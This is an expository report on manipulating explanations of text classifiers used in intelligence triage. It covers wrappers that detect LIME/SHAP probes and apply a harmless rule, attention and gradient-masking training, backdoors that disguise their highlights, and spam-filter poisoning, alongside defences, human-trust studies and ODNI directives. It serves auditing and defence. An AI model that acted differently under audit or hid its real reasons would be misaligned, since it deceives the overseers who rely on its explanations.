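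The last column shows that the classifier built to deceive SHAP sometimes departed from its real rule on real records. LIME adds random noise to every column, which can produce impossible values such as a fraction of a previous conviction. SHAP replaces some columns with typical values from the data, so its copies look more like real records and the detector confuses the two more often. When it mistakes a real record for a copy, the classifier applies the harmless rule. If the harmless rule agreed with the real one half the time by chance, the 75 per cent agreement for communities means that the classifier applied the harmless rule to about half of the real records. A supplier might lose customers over that many mistakes, even if nobody had asked for an explanation.

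SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoys. In that case, SHAP stopped ranking race first for 67 per cent of defendants and 71 per cent of communities. Slack and colleagues attributed this to the requirement that Shapley values add up to a fixed total, which spreads the credit around when no single feature deserves it. LIME had no such protection, and in a follow-up on the defendants, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reported that the wrapper shifted LIME's ranking to the decoys every time, with one decoy or two.

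The detector's accuracy affected LIME and SHAP differently. On the defendant data, LIME kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, and then failed almost completely. SHAP began to miss race at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original code and got nearly the same curves.

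Slack and colleagues varied the LIME setting that controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and the wrapper worked equally well throughout. Switching to another explainer helped the customer more. Wrappers built to deceive LIME failed against SHAP, and those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A supplier therefore needs to know, or guess, which explainer the customer will use.

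### The wrapper and "Marta"

Slack and colleagues used no text in these experiments, but their construction carries over easily. Take "The parcel is with Marta tonight" and a deceptive model that flags genuine messages if they contain "Marta". When its detector recognises an altered copy, the model outputs 1 if the copy contains "parcel" and 0 if it doesn't. With the three content words, and a detector that makes no mistakes, the outputs are:

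| Words left in the message | Rule the model applies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | "parcel" | 0 |
| parcel | "parcel" | 1 |
| tonight | "parcel" | 0 |
| parcel, tonight | "parcel" | 1 |
| Marta | "parcel" | 0 |
| parcel, Marta | "parcel" | 1 |
| Marta, tonight | "parcel" | 0 |
| parcel, Marta, tonight | "Marta" | 1 |

An honest model that looks for "parcel" would give exactly the same outputs, so LIME and SHAP both give "parcel" 1 and "Marta" 0, and LIME's fit has no error. Nobody could discover the deception from these eight numbers.

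Erasure, the usual check on a highlight, would confirm the false answer. If a tester deletes "parcel", the model treats the remaining text as an altered copy and outputs 0, but the output stays at 1 if the tester deletes "Marta" instead.

The decoy works less well when the message doesn't contain it. "Please call Marta tonight" has three content words, and the deceptive model flags it because of "Marta". None of the altered copies contains the decoy, "parcel", so the model outputs 0 for all of them. With equal weights on the rows, LIME's fit gives each word 0.25, since one of the four rows with the word has output 1 and none of the rows without it does. SHAP gives each word ⅓. Both methods therefore highlight the three words equally, and an analyst can't tell which one caused the flag.

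A flat pattern reveals little, because an honest model that required all three words would produce the same one. LIME fits the model poorly here (it predicts 0.5 for the full message, when the model outputs 1), but it would fit the honest model just as poorly. Only someone who repeatedly saw such patterns, always in messages that mentioned Marta, would have good reason to be suspicious.

Explaining an unflagged message reveals more of the deception. The deceptive model does not flag "The parcel arrives tonight", because the message is genuine and doesn't mention Marta. If "tonight" is deleted, the model flags the remaining text. SHAP therefore gives "parcel" ⅔ and the other two words −⅓ each, as if "parcel" were highly suspicious and "arrives" and "tonight" together cancelled that out. Analysts seldom ask why a message was not flagged, so an auditor would probably notice this oddity only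 by running the explainer on unflagged messages.

A better test is to change words but keep the message ordinary, as in "The letter is with Marta tonight" and "The parcel is with Anna tonight". If the detector classes both as genuine, the model flags the first and passes the second, which reveals its real rule.

An agency can also do this with messages it already has. Suppose the model flagged 3 of the 200 genuine messages in the archive that contain "parcel" but not "Marta", and 49 of the 50 that contain "Marta" but not "parcel". The test works because the wrapper is designed to apply the real rule to real messages, and without an explainer there are no altered copies for it to recognise. But someone has to think of testing "Marta", and the highlights would have pointed them to "parcel".

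Text creates difficulties for the deceiver as well. People send genuine messages like "parcel tonight?", which a detector trained to spot missing words may class as altered copies. If it did so for 5 per cent of genuine messages, the model would miss about 5 per cent of those that mention Marta without a parcel. In long documents, alterations can be hard to detect, because a 1,000-word report with one word deleted looks much like one with a typing error. LIME's copies would be easier to detect than those of leave-one-out because they usually lack many words. Researchers would have to measure these error rates on real messages to find out how well the wrapper works on text.

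### Attention that avoids forbidden words

There are direct demonstrations on text for attention and gradients. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to pay almost no attention to a list of forbidden words while still using them. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{T}m)$$

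Here $\alpha$ holds the share of attention each word gets, and $m$ has a 1 for each forbidden word and a 0 for the rest, so $\alpha^{T}m$ is the total share on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

The researchers chose tasks that a model could not do as well without the forbidden words. In one, it had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, after Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a useful clue. In another, it had to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia attached, and every word of the review was forbidden. The table shows results for BERT and for an older recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries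 information along from word to word:

| Task and network | Accuracy with forbidden words removed | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention on forbidden words | With the penalty: accuracy | Attention on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Occupation, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below 0.01% |
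| Film reviews, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

BERT classified nine out of ten reviews correctly while placing almost all its attention on a sentence unrelated to the film. The recurrent network lost much of its accuracy on the same task. Pruthi and colleagues think it had too little capacity to both classify the reviews and keep its attention on the unrelated sentence.

The networks learned to use information from the forbidden words despite the penalty. A recurrent network mixes each word's information into its neighbours before applying attention, so attention to "practices" can pick up the gender of the "she" before it. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on all pronouns to zero in a trained network that identified the gender of a biography's subject, it still got more than 99 per cent of the answers right. A simpler model that could not pass information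 between words learned longer vectors for the forbidden words. A vector made 100 times as long contributes as much with 1 per cent of the attention as the original would with all of it.

Three graduate students then reviewed highlights from the recurrent occupation models, 50 biographies for each version. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on gender and were about equally accurate. The sample of reviewers was very small, but they agreed almost perfectly. A supplier could use the same method to hide that a triage classifier depends on names common in one ethnic group. This gives an agency another reason to avoid using attention to explain a model's predictions, and it loses little by doing so because attention was a doubtful guide even without manipulation.

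### A second network that drowns out the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, left the original classifier's task and most of its verdicts alone. They trained a second, smaller network, the "facade", to give every class about the same score for any text, but with very steep gradients on words of their choice. Then they added the two together:

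$$\tilde f(y\mid x)=f_{orig}(y\mid x)+g(y\mid x)$$

The facade $g$ barely affects the classifier's prediction because it favours no class. But highlights based on plain gradients depend on a function's slope, which can be large even when its values are small. For example, $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never rises above 0.01, though its slope reaches 100.

In one version, the facade directed the gradients to function words such as "the" and "of". This is how often such a word came out on top in film reviews:

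| Highlight | Ordinary BERT | With the facade | With the facade, after also flattening BERT's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 12.5% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |

The merged model classified 99 per cent of the reviews the same way as the original. The integrated gradients method was much harder to mislead, because it adds the slopes together and the ups and downs of a ripple mostly cancel. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have weak gradients of its own, even this method failed nearly half the time on reviews. It failed far less often on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

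The facade can also be reused on a different task. Wang and colleagues merged one trained on film reviews with a classifier that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians. The average weight that plain gradients gave a gendered pronoun fell from 0.017 to 0.006, below the average for all words. Integrated gradients still showed the bias.

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so the facade does not affect them. Nobody had shown a single model that defeated all of these methods, and Wang and colleagues recommended using several that differ as much as possible. A supplier would then have to defeat each one without making the classifier perform worse. Disagreement between explainers would not prove fraud, because they often disagree about models that nobody has tampered with.

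### What highlights leave out even when nobody interferes

Highlights have some limits even when nobody has tampered with the model or its training data. When a message contains both "parcel" and "Marta", SHAP gives each word a score of ½ whether the classifier flags messages with either word or only messages with both. An analyst sees the same highlights in each case, but removing "parcel" reverses the verdict only if the classifier requires both words.

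Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up as Shapley values do, and linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, such as which features it uses wrongly or how its output changes near a particular input.

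The theorems show that a user cannot rely on these two properties to guarantee a useful answer. They don't show that SHAP fails on every model, and with the honest "Marta" model it gives exactly the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex explainers. For triage, the question might be whether the software would still have selected a message without the word "parcel". An agency that trusts its supplier can delete the word and run the model again. If it doesn't trust the supplier, it should instead replace the word with another that fits.

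The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) adds that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, "meeting" and "agenda" often appear together, so one accurate model may rely on the first word and an equally accurate one on the second. The four-line proof assumes only that equally good models can disagree in this way. An agency that retrains its classifier every month might therefore see the highlights change while the verdicts hardly do, and would be wrong to treat this as a sign of tampering.

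### One per cent of a spam filter's training messages

Some attackers only supply examples the model learns from. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how a sender could ruin SpamBayes, a filter that users retrain on the mail they receive. The attackers in these experiments could write any text in the body of an email, but they could not control the labels, and the filter always trained on their emails as spam.

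SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of the legitimate ones. Suppose there are 5,000 emails of each kind, and "invoice" is in 10 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If the filter then learns from 101 more spam emails that all contain "invoice", the score jumps to 0.52, and the word no longer helps a real invoice get through. (The filter also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which this example ignores.)

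Nelson and colleagues filled each attack email with a whole dictionary, so that it affected tens of thousands of words at once. Their most effective practical version used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussions. When 101 of these emails were added to 10,000 others, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, enough that most users would do better without the filter.

The attackers contributed only 101 emails, about 1 per cent of the messages. Judging by the figures for a slightly larger attack, those emails contained about three times as many words as the other 10,000 combined, so a simple limit on length would have removed them.

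In a narrower attack, which is harder to notice, the attacker guesses some of the words in an email that the victim will receive later, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam full of those words. When 300 attack emails were added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targeted emails. This figure is approximate because Nelson and colleagues tested only 20 targeted emails.

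They also tried a defence that measures the effect of each training message. It trains the filter on 20 trusted emails, once with the new message and once without it, and compares the errors on 50 others. Averaged over five random samples, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between the two caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary email. The defence did not work on the narrow attack, because that attack targets a future email that may not resemble any of the 50.

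### Retraining on collected messages

Retraining helps against padding, but an agency that retrains on the messages it collects lets its targets write some of the training data. How much influence this gives them depends on who labels the messages and how many examples of each kind there are.

If analysts label a target's messages as wanted, the target's ordinary words become suspicious. Wanted messages are rare, so a few can have a large effect. Suppose an agency's training set has 1,000 wanted messages and a million innocent ones, and "florist" appears in one in every 1,000 messages of each kind, which gives the word no weight. Adding thirty wanted messages from someone who keeps mentioning a florist barely changes the size of the training set, but it raises the word's frequency among wanted messages to 3 per cent. The word is now 30 times as frequent in wanted messages as in innocent ones,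 so a naive Bayes classifier adds 3.4 to the score of every message that contains it.

The target gains little from this, since analysts are already reading his messages. It hurts the analysts, who get more false alarms, and anyone who writes to a florist. It can easily happen by accident, because a real wedding in a suspect's family would have the same effect.

Nelson and colleagues expected attack emails that a filter learned as legitimate to be more powerful than their own, which it learned as spam, because they could get spam into the inbox. An agency would create this opening if its software labeled as innocent every message that analysts didn't open or follow up. Each coded message that got past the classifier would then train it to treat the code as harmless, and the next one would score lower. Again, this could happen without anyone intending it, as long as the senders kept using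 the same words.

An agency can reduce the risk by training only on messages that someone has read, and by limiting how many examples any one correspondent contributes. The first measure leaves the agency with fewer innocent examples. Neither measure helps if an analyst reads "The wedding is on Friday", believes it and labels it innocent.

This kind of contamination changes the model's reasons without hiding them. If a classifier has learned that "florist" is suspicious, LIME should highlight the word, and the highlight will be faithful to the model's reasoning. An analyst who keeps seeing "florist" marked in dull messages can report it, so highlights are useful for checking training data, though they are a poor way to check suppliers.

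### Backdoors that disguise their own highlights

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a trigger sets off. For example, a classifier might work normally except that it passes any message containing a particular rare phrase. Explainers tend to expose ordinary backdoors because the model relies on the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed that backdoors in image classifiers can control the explanation as well as the verdict. In a "red herring" attack, the trigger changes the verdict and moves the highlight to something uninformative. In a "full disguise" attack, the trigger changes the verdict but leaves the highlight where it would otherwise have been, so an analyst sees nothing unusual.

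A later paper on defences, *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024), describes three of these attacks as a form of fine-tuning. The attacker slightly adjusts a finished model using inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the verdicts and explanations they want. Ordinary training uses texts and labels but no target explanations. Someone who only contributes examples could therefore plant a plain backdoor, which an explainer may expose, but would have much more trouble planting one that also produces a misleading explanation. For that they would need to control how the model is trained.

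The proposed defence uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers with averages stored during training. Transformers normally use a different step that stores no such averages, so the defence may not work for current text classifiers. Text triggers also differ from the patches in these image experiments because a recipient reads them as part of the message.

A model can also be trained to produce misleading counterfactual explanations, which, instead of marking words, describe the smallest change that would have reversed a verdict. In their 2021 follow-up, Slack and colleagues trained models on the data about communities so that the changes found by one common algorithm were, on average, about equally large for two groups (35.7 and 35.3 on their scale). When they added a small secret adjustment to records from the second group, that group's average fell to 1.8. An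 auditor who didn't know about the adjustment would conclude that the model treated both groups alike.

A target of collection would want a trigger that makes the classifier treat a message as innocent. Hiding the classifier's real reasons for that decision matters only if an auditor samples rejected messages and uses the software to explain the rejections.

### Repairs

**More realistic copies.** The wrapper fails if its detector cannot distinguish an explainer's copies from real data. Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with records from a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks in which one invents records and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Saito and colleagues also used the second network to discard unconvincing copies. They attacked the result with the original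 wrapper, and then with a wrapper whose builder had full access to the new generator. This is how often the explainer ranked the sensitive feature first:

| Records | Features | Ordinary LIME | Realistic copies | Realistic copies, attacker has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 9 | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| Loan applicants | 9 | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities | 100 | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

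The method worked very well on the defendant data and poorly on the communities data, which had many more features to imitate. Even there, when tested against the original wrapper, it ranked the sensitive feature among the top ten for 84 per cent of records. Ordinary LIME did so for 9 per cent, which is about what chance would give. An agency could therefore benefit somewhat from the method if it showed analysts ten words instead of one. However, messages have far more possible features than any of these tables, and Saito and colleagues did not test the method on text.

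In *SHLIME*, Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's slow decline against strong ones. On the defendants, the combination kept finding race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then found it gradually less often. But they tested it only against wrappers designed for LIME or for SHAP, and acknowledge that they built none for the combination.

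In the "Marta" example, the deceptive model makes both explainers give "parcel" a weight of 1 and "Marta" a weight of 0, so the products are also 1 and 0. Multiplying two negative weights also loses their sign. If both explainers gave a word −0.5, marking it as evidence of innocence, the product would be +0.25 and the word would look like evidence of guilt.

**Fluent replacements.** *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace the words that LIME would remove, so that the classifier receives whole sentences. The other words stay exactly as they were. For "The parcel is with Marta tonight", the eight versions might combine "parcel" or "letter", "Marta" or "Anna", and "tonight" or "tomorrow". If the deceptive model's detector accepts them all as genuine, the model applies its real rule to each one. The four versions with "Marta" then get 1, the four with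 "Anna" get 0, and LIME correctly gives "Marta" the whole weight.

That is how it should work in principle. Mihaila and colleagues did not report a test on deceptive models. They explained 150 short texts and compared the weights with words that people had marked as important. Their score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random weights would get about 0.5:

| Texts | LIME | LIME-LLM |
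|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

Agreement with people shows that highlights are plausible, not that they are faithful. A wrapper would make LIME highlight plausible words too. LIME's score of 0.255 is also strange, because a method that picked up no signal would score about 0.5. Its weights may have had the opposite sign from the one the scoring assumed, in which case the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

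An agency would also have practical problems. Each explanation requires a call to a language model, and an agency could not send intercepted messages to an outside company. Safety filters may block violent text. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that such filters are why an earlier tool, which paraphrased texts freely, gave no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the hateful posts. A supplier who knew which language model the agency used could also train a detector on that model's replacements, as Saito and colleagues' second attacker did with the generator.

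An agency that receives the source code can easily find a crude wrapper, because the code contains two models and an instruction that chooses between them. The agency cannot inspect the code if it receives only a service that returns scores. A supplier might also train a single network to imitate the whole wrapper, which would leave no such instruction to find, although Slack and colleagues did not try this.

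Weights are much harder to inspect than code. Wang and colleagues interleaved the facade with the original classifier layer by layer. This leaves blocks of zeros in the merged model where the two networks don't connect, but to hide these, a supplier can shuffle the rows and columns and add a little noise to the zeros. In preliminary experiments, neither change affected the result. The merged model had the same size and layout as the larger standard version of BERT and ran on the same code, so its dimensions would not look odd. Retraining the model might remove the facade, but if the highlights then changed, the agency could not tell whether it had removed a facade or altered a model that never had one.

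The agency's most reliable precaution is to train the classifier and write the explainer itself. It would still depend on its own staff, its labelled data and any pretrained model it started from.

### Who could mount each attack

| Attack | Who could mount it | What else they would need | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper against LIME or SHAP | A supplier, or an insider who can replace the model | A sample of realistic messages and knowledge of the explainer | Fluent replacements, verdicts on archived messages, source code |
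| Attention that avoids certain words | Whoever trains the model | A list of words to hide | Any good explainer that doesn't use attention |
| Facade that misdirects gradients | A supplier, an insider, or the publisher of a model that the agency downloads | Access to the weights | LIME, SHAP and often integrated gradients |
| Backdoor that disguises its highlights | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | Someone to put the trigger into messages | Retesting flagged messages with unusual phrases added |
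| Contaminated training data | Targets, annotators and data suppliers | An idea of which label the messages will get | Measuring each batch's effect on trusted examples |

A supplier would most likely hide a model's reasons for a purpose unrelated to targets, such as getting a classifier that relies on surnames or nationality through an audit. Slack, Pruthi and Wang all had a similar situation in mind. Analysts using that classifier would receive misleading highlights about every message, including those from people who have never tried to hide anything.

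A target of collection can do only the last of these alone, and he would not know whether the agency retrains on his messages or how it labels them. He would need help with the others from someone who can change the model. A hostile intelligence service might manage to place such a person at a supplier, but a smuggler probably could not. Anyone with that access would also have simpler options than false highlights, such as making the classifier ignore a particular sender.

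## How readers respond to misleading highlights, and what analytic standards require

A misleading highlight does harm only if it changes someone's decision. An agency may approve a bad classifier because its highlights look sensible, as a dishonest supplier would want. Or an analyst may dismiss a correctly flagged message because the highlighted words look harmless, as a target of collection would want. Experiments on people have produced striking evidence of the first mistake but only indirect evidence about the second.

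### Law students and a biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They showed the students 37 facts that courts had recorded about defendants and asked which ones a model should use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

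Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model was a short list of if-then rules, so they could show it to some of the students in full. They also had software write three explanations of the model, each a list of if-then rules that agreed with the model on 97 to 99 per cent of defendants.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

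| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students (9.1 per cent is presumably one in eleven), so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent means little. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also show that most of them were checking for race and gender. The instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but they still trusted the model.

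An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other facts about a defendant can stand in for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the degree of match fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr]$$

Here $B$ is the model, $E$ is the explanation, and $\ell$ can be 1 when they give different answers and 0 when they agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. In their example, two features are always equal, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other, so the model and explanation always give the same answer.

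The same could happen with text. If "parcel" and "Marta" occur in exactly the same archived messages, the rule "flag anything with 'parcel'" matches every output of a model that flags messages containing "Marta". The rule has perfect fidelity on the archive, but it isn't faithful, because the model never used "parcel".

This deception also requires less access to the model than the wrapper that Slack and colleagues built did. Lakkaraju and Bastani's software selected what the explanation mentioned without changing the model. A company that sold only the explanation software could therefore mislead an agency about an honest supplier's classifier.

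However, the students judged a whole model from a summary of its rules, without reading any messages or deciding any individual cases. The closest evidence on text is a small test by Pruthi and colleagues, in which three graduate students stopped noticing a classifier's reliance on gender once the researchers had manipulated its attention weights. Both studies measured the first mistake, trusting a bad model.

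### Highlighted reviews

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether highlights help people make individual decisions. In the earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with AI help 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it taught them nothing about when the AI was wrong.

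Bansal and colleagues therefore chose material on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, many of whom failed the screening questions. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was mostly positive or negative. A transformer classifier recommended an answer for each review and was right on 42 of the 50. One group saw the recommendation and the classifier's confidence in it. Other groups also saw highlights, which in some groups came from LIME. Each group had about 100 people, who earned five cents for every correct answer and a bonus for scores above 90 per cent, which they could not reach just by copying the classifier.

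For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they also saw the model's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding LIME's highlights for the recommended answer gave 88 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Highlights made no significant difference for book reviews either. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test, and explanations written by people did not help significantly.

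The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights made people agree with the classifier more whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to be more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions gave a similar result. But on book reviews, people with highlights did about 5 per cent better when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see its mistakes there and learned to rely on it less. The classifier was wrong about only eight reviews in each set, so these patterns may depend heavily on which eight they were.

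Highlights may have added little to what participants could learn from the confidence score. When the researchers divided each set at the median confidence, the classifier had made one mistake in the more confident half and seven in the other. A participant who took more care over low scores would have focused on the messages where most of the mistakes were. A triage system could also show analysts a confidence score, but a sender who pads a message lowers that score too.

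Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence on both sides. In a pilot study with a simpler classifier, this made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations. The researchers say that if a review began with a positive sentence but ended negatively, and only the first sentence were highlighted, people could easily stop reading there, but they did not measure how much people read. In the main study, some participants saw evidence for both answers only when the classifier was unsure. These participants agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

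Participants' opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. When experts chose the evidence and showed both sides in uncertain cases, the share of participants who called the help useful rose from 57 to 70 per cent for beer reviews, from 49 to 65 per cent for book reviews and from 45 to 63 per cent for logic questions. But these participants were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. An agency that chose highlighting software by asking analysts what they liked could easily pay for something that doesn't improve their decisions.

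### Dismissing a correct flag

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary highlights, if anything, made people more likely to accept correct recommendations. But those highlights marked the words that best supported the recommendation. A target would want highlights that support a correct recommendation poorly, and the experiment did not test highlights that someone had altered to look uninteresting. The closest evidence comes from the pilot study, in which participants said they were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to fit the classifier's behaviour. Such confusion might lead an analyst to dismiss a message or to read it more carefully.

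Analysts also work under different conditions from these participants. The classifier labelled 84 per cent of the reviews correctly, whereas an analyst may find one useful message in a hundred flagged ones. Someone who expects most flags to be false needs little reason to dismiss another. The participants learned after every review whether they had been right, but an analyst may never find out that a dismissed message mattered. Both differences suggest dull highlights could influence analysts more than they would have influenced these crowd workers. But analysts' training and knowledge of their cases might protect them.

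An agency could measure the effect of altered highlights with messages it already knows are important. It would mix them with ordinary flagged messages, show each one with its original highlights, altered highlights or none, and compare the share of important messages that analysts open in each group. If altered highlights reduced that share from 70 to 60 per cent, the experiment would need about 350 important messages in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if a few analysts made all the decisions, since one person's habits affect every message that person sees.

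### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees American intelligence agencies and sets the rules their analysts write under. The main ones are in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Later amendments require annual training in the standards and make ODNI's ombudsman for analysis more independent. ODNI still lists the directive in its official *Intelligence Community Directives*.

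The first of its nine "tradecraft standards" requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They may need to cover accuracy, completeness and "possible denial and deception". Denial means keeping information from an opponent, and deception means making the opponent believe something false. Naseer's emails, as the prosecutors read them, did both, because the code hid the plan and the talk of brides gave readers a false story to believe.

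Two other standards apply to such emails. Analysts must separate intelligence from their assumptions and judgments. Here the intelligence is that Naseer announced a *nikah* between two dates, and the judgment is that *nikah* meant an attack. Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. A report on the emails should therefore have considered that he might be getting married.

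These standards apply to "analytic products", such as the reports that analysts write for policymakers. A message that an analyst dismissed after glancing at its highlights does not appear in any report. ODNI's directive requires agencies to evaluate their products regularly, but an evaluator reading a finished report cannot see which messages the author never opened. The directive also requires analysis to draw on all relevant available information, and directs agencies to identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them. An agency could reasonably count unopened messages as such a gap, but the directive does not mention triage.

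The standard on methods could still apply to a classifier. Suppose the software starts flagging fewer of a group's messages, and a report concludes that the group has lost interest in explosives. The group may instead have adopted a code, so the report should explain how the software selects messages. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides for "source descriptors", short notes on the qualities of a source that matter to a particular judgment. A note could record that the senders knew they were under surveillance.

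### What guidance on AI requires of explanations

Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that the CIA plans to have AI triage material for its analysts and that the NSA is exploring the idea.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505), issued in January 2025 and later amended, sets the general rules for such systems. It makes staff responsible for any analysis or decision they base on AI. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject a system's recommendations, and where relevant, agencies must design systems so that analysts can meet the standards in Directive 203. Agencies must also audit their systems and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance.

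Directive 505 does not itself require systems to explain their outputs, or require explanations to be faithful. It refers agencies to separate ethics guidance, including ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. When officials presented the principles in 2020, one said that AI had to produce results "that policy makers can interpret", according to Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020). Misleading highlights can meet that requirement. The third explanation that the law students saw was easy to interpret, and nearly all of them drew the wrong conclusion from it.

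In practice, analysts can also use their right to challenge an output only when they see that output. They can reject a flag they disagree with, but they can't object when a classifier gives a padded message a low score and leaves it off their list.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinded the 2024 memorandum on which Directive 505 had based its rules on managing risk, along with "associated guidance". The ethics principles are older than the 2024 memorandum, so they probably remain in force. According to an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a federal statute also requires the director's AI policies to follow ODNI's ethics guidance.

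The new memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and does not mention explanations. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. A classifier that fails whenever someone pads a message would presumably not qualify. The White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge. This would help against a supplier who tampers with a classifier after delivery. A supplier who delivers a classifier that is already deceptive has no need to modify it, so the agency would have to catch the deception in testing.

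The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing that AI. Parts of the testing methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether the methods cover misleading highlights.

### Reading the whole message

The two directives do not specify what an analyst should do with a highlighted message. The obvious precaution is to read the whole message before dismissing it. This defeats most text-only attacks on highlights, because an analyst who reads "The parcel is with Marta tonight" will see "Marta" even if the software doesn't highlight it. The review with the negative ending supports this precaution, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare people who read everything with people who read only the highlights.

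The rule takes little time to follow for short texts but much more for long ones. Participants took around 17 seconds over each review. At that rate, one person would need about 47 hours to get through the 10,000 false alarms from the hypothetical detector in the first section. If each item were a 20-page document, nobody could follow the rule for all of them, and an agency would have to reserve it for items connected with known targets.

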